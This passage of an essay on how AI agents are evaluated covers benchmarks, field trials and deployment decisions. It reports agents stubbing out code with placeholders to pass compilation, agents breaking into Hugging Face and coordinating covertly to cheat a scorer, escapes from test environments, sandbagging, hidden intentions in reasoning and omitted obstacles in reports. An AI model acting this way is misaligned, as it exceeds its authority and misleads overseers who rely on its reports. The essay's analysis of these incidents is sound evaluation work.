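The third benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), contains 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks take about two hours on average. In one, the agent has to decide whether information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The same folders also contain files about an unrelated client and other countries' privacy laws. This tests whether the agent can apply the right rule, but the request already specifies which law matters.

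In APEX-Agents, an AI model marks the answers against the experts' criteria. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion (*Is Bash All You Need?*, 2026). How consistently AI judges mark depends on who writes the criteria. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), agreement between AI judges of the same work rose from 0.46 to 0.60 (where 1 is perfect) when the judges used criteria written by experts instead of by a language model.

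| Benchmark | What counts as success | First top score | Top score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | An AI judge finds that the answer meets every criterion | 24% | 30% |

These scores differ widely because they come from different kinds of work judged by different standards, so they don't show that agents can do 74% of one job and 4% of another.

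Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents to accompany real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job. The agent receives one request and hands in one set of results. It can't ask the client what they want or show them a draft, and it doesn't have to consider the company's policies or strategy. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide only the files that the task requires. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, although nobody knows how closely this resembles the disorder of a real office. Brand and Burnham think that even very high scores would mainly mean that people spent more time planning, delegating and checking.

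### Harder projects with automatic marking

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected work from more than 250 experts in a wider range of fields. The experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, along with the correct results and marking criteria. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, about 150 of them public. A program does most of the marking, however, so good work can fail for the same reasons as on SWE-bench.

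OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 did best across all the public tasks, fully passing 24.0%. It passed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest tier and 22.7% of those in a tier chosen to cover every field, but none of the 38 in the hardest tier. In the main tests, no system passed more than one of those 38 (2.6%).

The near-zero results in the hardest tier partly reflect selection, because Sun and colleagues reserved that tier for tasks that most agents fail completely. These results are useful for measuring future progress but do not show how often agents fail at professional work in general. Counting only full passes also hides partial success. In the easiest tier, Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7 points out of 100, though an owner might not be able to use work that is two-thirds right.

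The same system scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It fully passed only 23.3% of 105 tasks from Agents' Last Exam that agents can also attempt from the command line. A company relying on the Terminal-Bench score would have badly overestimated how well the system could do the kind of work in Agents' Last Exam.

Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code agent. In about three-quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. It often wrote its own short programs when an expert would have used specialist software. The researchers blame a lack of specialist knowledge, which is plausible because an agent can't be expected to choose engineers' usual method if it doesn't know it. But choosing an approach is also part of practical judgment, and a worker who lacked the knowledge could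 look it up first.

### Two research questions and six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was designed to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to answer each question and write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then reviewed the results.

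Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents, and ask AI reviewers for comments. The original papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

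The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, but that the experiments were badly chosen and the conclusions went beyond the evidence. In the study of data for tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help.

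Both agents gave up on their best ideas quickly. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper about why those approaches had failed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions themselves, which could have made them less open to approaches other than their own. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate rapidly without human researchers, which could have affected how they interpreted the failures. They published the reviews and the available logs so that others could check their interpretation.

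To test whether the agent software had caused the problems, they repeated the experiment on data for tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mainly on artificial changes to the data. But it also produced nothing new, and most of the other problems reappeared.

### Poor judgment or missing information

An agent's work can be unacceptable because the agent made bad decisions, or because it lacked information or comments that a human worker would have had. One way to tell these causes apart is to supply what was missing and see whether the work improves.

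Nobody has reported sending the maintainers' comments on METR's patches back to the agents for revision. If most of the revised patches were then acceptable, the lack of feedback would explain much of the gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions. An agent could have learned some of a project's standards by reading the surrounding code, so ignoring those was arguably poor judgment. But it couldn't have known a maintainer's personal preferences. The maintainers also rejected a third of the human patches, which suggests that such preferences mattered.

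OpenAI tested the effect of missing context by cutting the GDPval instructions to 42% of their original length. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, and GPT-5 did worse. Some of the decline was a failure of practical judgment, because finding the relevant data in a set of files is part of deciding what to do. But a good worker would also have asked what format the client wanted, and the agent had no one to ask.

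In GDPval, GPT-5 often produced documents with obvious visual faults, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs. In a further experiment, OpenAI instructed the model to look at each document before handing it in and gave it other advice on formatting. The share of tasks in which the model inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and serious formatting errors in slides fell from 86% to 64%.

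GPT-5 could evidently inspect its documents but usually didn't. This is a failure to recognise when work is finished, and it was easy to correct with an added instruction. However, the person who wrote the instruction supplied the missing judgment, much as an examiner supplies structure for a patient with frontal lobe damage. An agent's owner can add instructions only for problems they have foreseen.

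Lack of feedback is a less convincing explanation for the agents in the research study, because they received many AI reviews, which identified most of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, and neither went back to look for a better approach.

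Other explanations are possible. The AI reviews mixed serious objections with minor ones, and since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they could not report that they had failed to find an answer. Some coauthors attribute the failures to a lack of creativity or to fixation on an early idea. An agent that recognises its approach is hopeless but can't think of another has a different problem from one that doesn't recognise the approach is hopeless.

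The agents' use of time and money is better evidence of poor judgment, because noticing that plenty was left didn't require a new idea. They could check their remaining budgets at any time and, according to the logs, often did. Both Opus 4.8 agents spent less than half of their money. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake, spending all but a few hundred dollars of its $3,000 in just over two days. It saved the rest for writing the paper, with nearly 100 hours left. One of the Opus agents declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

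## Field trials and the record of deployed systems

Expert reviewers can judge whether AI work is good, but not whether the people who use the AI end up better off. A randomised trial can test this by allowing AI for some tasks or people and withholding it from others. Reports on deployed systems lack this comparison group, but they can cover weeks of an agent's work and include unplanned events.

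### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

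Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, while outside experts had predicted cuts of 39% (economics) and 38% (machine learning). After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were reasonably good at estimating in general but wrong about the effect of AI. Much of what people report about deployed systems consists of similar impressions.

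The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Their projects averaged over a million lines of code and had unwritten expectations that were unavailable to the AI. Becker and colleagues think the same tools could save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The programmers could also ignore the AI whenever they expected it not to help, so the slowdown partly reflects their judgment about when to use it.

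This result is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second trial using newer tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). Tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect. But METR thinks the real saving was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

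Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI cuts three of them to half an hour each but makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 4.5 hours out of 20, or about 23%. If the programmer keeps two of those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of 1.5 hours out of 16, or about 9%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people otherwise willing to work without AI. Some programmers did other work while an agent was running, so their recorded hours are unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall saving at 6%, with estimates between 5% and 25% depending on context. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit has grown, and is redesigning the study. The reluctance to work without AI suggests that the tools had improved,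 though the first trial showed that programmers can misjudge how much the tools help them.

### Medical advice that got lost in conversation

Unlike a programmer, who can run AI-written code to see if it works, a patient usually has no quick way to check medical advice. In a trial led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested AI medical advice with 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. One group could consult whatever they normally would at home, often an internet search. The others had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+.

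Given the full text of a case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They chose a course of action about as well as the comparison group did, but the comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

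The first losses came during the conversations:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants first gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. A good doctor would have asked for the rest, but a written exam question doesn't test asking because it already contains the symptoms.

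Participants then left out much of what the models got right. A relevant condition came up in at least 65.7% of conversations but appeared in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so participants must have dropped a correct suggestion in more than 47% of those conversations. Only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were relevant, which made it hard for participants to know which to keep. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

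Standard tests would not have predicted these problems. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions on the same topics as the cases. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on the questions than participants using the models scored on the cases, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which would be a much cheaper way to test a medical assistant. The simulated patients got better results than the real participants, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly.

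Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

Nobody in the Oxford trial was ill. A person with a real headache might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well. The models are also old, and a newer one that asked better questions could recover much of what was lost in the conversations. The trial can't show how well current models would do, but it shows that a high score on medical questions is not enough to certify a model as an adviser to the public.

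### A better model or better procedures in the office shop

The agent that ran Anthropic's office shop lost money over the first phase of Project Vend, and Anthropic reported that the agent once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. A test of business knowledge probably wouldn't reveal that an agent might do this after weeks at work.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave the shopkeeper a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash that set goals and approved strategies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that direct discounts fell by about 80% and that the shop gave away half as many items. But it calls the new hierarchy's results mixed because the AI "struggled with authority". Seymour Cash was also ready to sign the illegal onion contract, and a second agent is a weak safeguard if it has the same gaps in knowledge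 as the first.

The shop got newer models and new procedures at the same time, so its better results don't show how much each contributed, but the pattern of mistakes suggests that the procedures accounted for much of the improvement. In the first phase, the model could already explain why the discounts were a bad idea, so it probably needed something to make it act on that conclusion more than it needed better arithmetic. In the second phase, the shop improved in areas where the agent now had to seek a manager's approval or go through a human, and some of its strangest decisions concerned things that no procedure covered, such as hiring a security officer. But these are a few incidents that Anthropic chose to publish, and a better model may also have been better at following the procedures.

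Four shops could settle the question if each ran a different combination of old or new model and old or new procedures. Because customers differ between offices, the shops would have to swap combinations every few weeks. If the old model did nearly as well as the new one under the new procedures, an owner could write better procedures instead of waiting for a higher-scoring model.

### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

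*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger job that went well. Bun is a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, and Jarred Sumner wrote the first version. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and mistakes in handling memory kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days.

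Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the writer's reasoning, and a fourth fixed them. When the code was written, none of it worked. The copies cleared about 16,000 compiler errors, then fixed failing tests until the full suite passed on all six platforms. At standard prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

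This task was unusually favourable because the existing program defined what each new file should do. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check both versions. On Linux there were more than 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. An agent could quickly find out whether a change had worked, whereas a shopkeeper may wait weeks to learn that a price was wrong. Mistakes also did little harm, because users kept the old version while the agents worked on the new one.

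Sumner made most of the decisions that required practical judgment. He decided that the rewrite was worth trying, that the agents should translate everything at once, and that they should copy the old design instead of improving it. He also decided when the result was good enough to merge. For most of the 11 days he monitored the agents and changed their instructions when something went wrong. By the definition used here, the port was only partly an extended task for the agents, since he set the priorities and feedback came early.

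The agents made some poor decisions of their own. Within minutes of starting on the full set of files, some ran commands that disrupted the others' work. Later, when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which satisfied the instruction but defeated its purpose. An owner who looked only at the falling number of errors would have thought the work was going well. Sumner noticed the placeholders and told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

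Even the huge test suite missed some faults. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then broke), and Sumner's team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an essential step ran in the developers' test version but was missing from the version for users.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found signs that it contained the new version of Bun. This confirms that Anthropic relies on the port, but not that the port is as stable as Sumner says.

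Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year. METR's first trial is a reason to distrust programmers' estimates of the time AI saves, but even if the engineers had needed only a tenth of that time, they would have spent about 110 days of work between them, compared with Sumner's 11 days plus the later repairs. The port is strong evidence that current agents can do a very large amount of skilled work when an expert sets the direction and the results are easy to check.

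### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had set up without permission, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although their instructions allowed them to attack only a specified program through a specified weakness. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

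Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had given the motive as stealing the benchmark's solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be completed that way. The agents soon found other ways to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them.

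No such check existed. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help one another. One OpenAI researcher noted that their training had included collaboration with other agents in some situations, which might explain this inclination. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that called the activity malicious and declined to take part, but more than 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in.

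The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse the transcripts. They warn that these agents made errors, showed poor judgment and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The number of agents involved is therefore better established than the reasons for their behaviour.

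The Decoder reports that, according to METR, agents at Anthropic have also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### Weak judgment or a tendency to break rules

The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of practical judgment, because the agents chose the wrong goal and ignored a rule that applied. Agents can fail this way for different reasons. The agents that nearly signed the onion contract lacked information, but the ExploitGym agents had the relevant rule in their instructions and discussed it at length. Repeating the rule would probably not have helped much, so their behaviour looks more like a propensity to put a passing score ahead of the limits on how to get it.

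Weak judgment also played a part. The agents put days of effort into defeating a check that they had inferred from a research paper. A sensible worker who finds that a task is impossible stops and says so, but agents that had learned to treat a failing score as the worst outcome might not see this as an option.

A hacking benchmark measures only how often an agent can break into the target programs, so missing this propensity is not a flaw in the benchmark. But it would be a mistake to treat a high score as evidence that the agent will stay within its authority. If anything, greater skill makes a violation more serious, since an agent that was inclined to cheat but couldn't break into anything would not have harmed Hugging Face.

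A test can detect agents' propensity to break rules only if it puts them in a situation where doing so gives them an advantage. Impossible tasks do this well, but benchmark makers usually regard them as defects. OpenAI, for example, audited its coding benchmarks for tasks that a correct solution could not pass. Removing these tasks gives a fairer measure of ability, but also removes the condition in which agents are most likely to cheat. An evaluator could keep some impossible tasks in a separate test and record whether the agent reports the problem, gives up or breaks the rules.

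Such a test would need strict containment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Why the record gives no failure rate

It is hard to say how often outcomes like the Bun port or the attack on Hugging Face happen, because the rate depends on which agents are counted. In the Hugging Face case, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, or 58%. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and even if the total was only 20,000, the share falls to 3.5%.

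Neither percentage predicts what a single agent would do in an ordinary office. Many of the agents that misbehaved had impossible tasks, which an office might rarely assign. The agents also influenced one another, so the 700 decisions to join were not independent, and it might be more accurate to count them as one failure in one very large experiment. If a few agents had not found a way in, perhaps none of the others would have attacked.

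Successes are just as hard to count. If 1,000 companies tried to translate a large program with AI and 1% succeeded, there would be ten success stories, and most of the other 990 would probably write nothing. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically. To calculate a rate from such a log, companies would also have to record how many tasks their agents attempted without incident and how much a person helped. Without Sumner's supervision, the agents in the Bun port might have delivered a program full of empty placeholders.

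Even a company with perfect records would need about 3,000 consecutive tasks without a violation to show with 95% confidence that an agent exceeds its authority in fewer than one task in 1,000. At ten extended tasks a week, that would take nearly six years. The office shop changed models during its second phase, so a small business would probably replace its agent many times before it had enough evidence to certify the first one.

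## How capability scores are used in deployment decisions

Few owners can wait six years for a failure rate, so most make deployment decisions with the evidence they have, much of which is test scores. High scores are a reason to give a system work if the test covers professional tasks, but a reason to restrict it if the test covers hacking or biology.

OpenAI used scores both to promote GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model that operates desktop software, and to decide which protections it needed when it was released in October 2026. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI advertised a score 15 percentage points above the predecessor's on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional projects, at about a third of the cost. OpenAI suggested using Terra to read invoices and enter the details into accounting software. It also announced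 that Terra had reached the highest danger level for hacking on OpenAI's scale, so the model kept the protections built for the more powerful GPT-6 Astra.

### Why danger is easier to show than reliability

The benchmark score justifies giving Terra a firm's invoices only if the benchmark measures something the job requires, the result carries over to the firm's own suppliers and software, the job doesn't depend on some other ability that Terra lacks, and failures are rare enough. On OpenAI's internal set of prompts designed to cause errors, Terra made errors 4.3% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 16.7% at a low one. At those rates, a firm with 1,000 invoices a month would have between 43 and 167 mistakes to find. Ordinary invoices are presumably easier than those prompts, but the firm can't tell how much easier without testing Terra on some.

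OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, "for your hardest projects". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. A buyer can use that comparison to rank the two models, but not to work out how often either would fail at the buyer's hardest projects.

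A safety team can conclude more from a high hacking score because it only needs to know whether the model can do something dangerous at all. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten would be useless as a bookkeeper, but an attacker who can run it 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one success and can ignore the failures. The attacker can also supply the practical judgment, by choosing the target and deciding when to stop, so a model with poor judgment can still be very dangerous.

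The consequences of a mistake are also different. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Safeguards that cost $1 billion and would prevent a $200 billion loss are worth having if the chance of that loss is above 0.5%. Evidence can therefore justify safeguards even when it is far too weak to justify handing over the accounts.

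### The tests behind the Astra decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

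In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, based on its own evaluations and expert assessments. It tightened its controls without waiting for proof, which makes sense when a missed danger does much more harm than a false alarm.

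OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the question by September 1. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

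The perfect score was the weakest part of this evidence, since a model can memorise published attacks. Attacks on flaws that were still unknown were stronger evidence because Astra could not have memorised them. The experts also watched Astra carry out the dangerous activity itself, so OpenAI hardly had to extrapolate from a test to the real world. People still had to judge whether success against these targets counted as success against "many" systems.

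To release Astra, OpenAI also had to conclude that its safeguards were good enough. This conclusion is as demanding as the buyer's because it requires the safeguards to work reliably. In a set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts on Astra were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, so this is not an estimate of the risk in use. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

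OpenAI also tested how Astra would behave when nobody was trying to misuse it. The test used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents had been attempting when they broke into Hugging Face, and recorded whether a model tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

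OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating intentions in its written reasoning, so the fall in flags could be partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's list of limitations to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

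The decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the High level for self-improvement involved more extrapolation. A model reaches that level if its effect on real work is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The tests covered much narrower tasks, such as finding the cause of a failed experiment and shortening the training of a small language model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi thinks that the tests alone give an incomplete picture but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. An employer would be unwise to hire an engineer on this evidence alone, but it is adequate reason for closer monitoring, because a mistake would result in some unnecessary monitoring.

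### Low scores as reassurance

Under a safety framework, developers can also treat low scores as a reason to omit safeguards, which is a riskier inference. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy.

A low score is reassuring only if the test drew out everything the model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to test this way as a common feature of such policies. A model may also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can either find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when instructed to.

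The biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard a low score can be to interpret. According to thezvi's account of the system card, scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High level and rose slightly on those for Critical. One outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found some gains and losses. Two experts judged the model weak at devising threats. OpenAI rated the model High but not Critical.

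thezvi thinks the evaluators most likely disagreed because the model sensed that it was being evaluated and held back. The card reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. But the evaluators also used different tests, which could explain the disagreement without any sandbagging. OpenAI has begun to prepare safeguards for the Critical level in biology, which is sensible when the scores are inconclusive.

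Anthropic, whose counterpart to OpenAI's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, judges some new models by comparing them with models it has already released. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). The card adds that Opus 5 shows no new worrying alignment properties. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 similarly says that stronger models already exist, and rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

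This argument requires scores only to rank two models, which is what benchmarks do best. Its weakness is that it compares the models "overall", and a model with a lower average can still be better at a particular dangerous task. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi describes evaluations on which Opus 5 was ahead of Fable 5. Anthropic therefore has to compare the models on each dangerous ability as well as overall.

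The same capability can also lead to different decisions for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company released in two forms. Fable 5.1, the general-use form, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

### Held back for conduct

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, Bloomberg reports, the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The decision did not depend on a capability score, and after a summer in which agents had exceeded their authority, a higher score on professional tasks would not have helped.

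GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. Its system card, as quoted by thezvi, says it scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar fault was among those that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, though GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 on this. If OpenAI stated a maximum failure rate for each fault, outsiders could check whether it had held both models to the same standard.

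OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a day after the release, describes how the company now widens a model's access. A model starts in research, in a sealed environment with no live internet connection, then goes to OpenAI's employees for practical work, and finally to customers. It needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies mostly on containment in the early stages, when it knows least about how the model behaves, and more on the model's conduct later. GPT-6 Astra also had to pass alignment tests before internal use and spend a period in restricted use before more employees got access to it as a coding agent.

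OpenAI eventually wants a "safety case" before it continues any major training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, an OpenAI paper, defines this as a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case resembles the validity argument Kane proposed for tests. OpenAI concedes that rigorous safety cases are harder to make for AI, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

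### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act places its main evaluation duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The evaluations are meant to identify dangers, and the article does not require providers to show that their models can handle long tasks well in a customer's workplace.

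OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same emphasis. It explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and it covers risks including cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. It applies to models above the computing-power thresholds that the laws specify, whereas the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds.

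Illinois SB 315 calls for annual independent audits. An audit could reveal that a company ignores its own rules, which no benchmark would show. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra within 75 days, so yearly audits are too infrequent to provide evidence about each model before customers rely on it, let alone evidence from long tasks in customers' workplaces.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can follow its models more closely. In November, OpenAI gave four organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, plans to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI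 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. This would provide evidence from real work, but OpenAI could release another model before the four months are over. thezvi also objects that the access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

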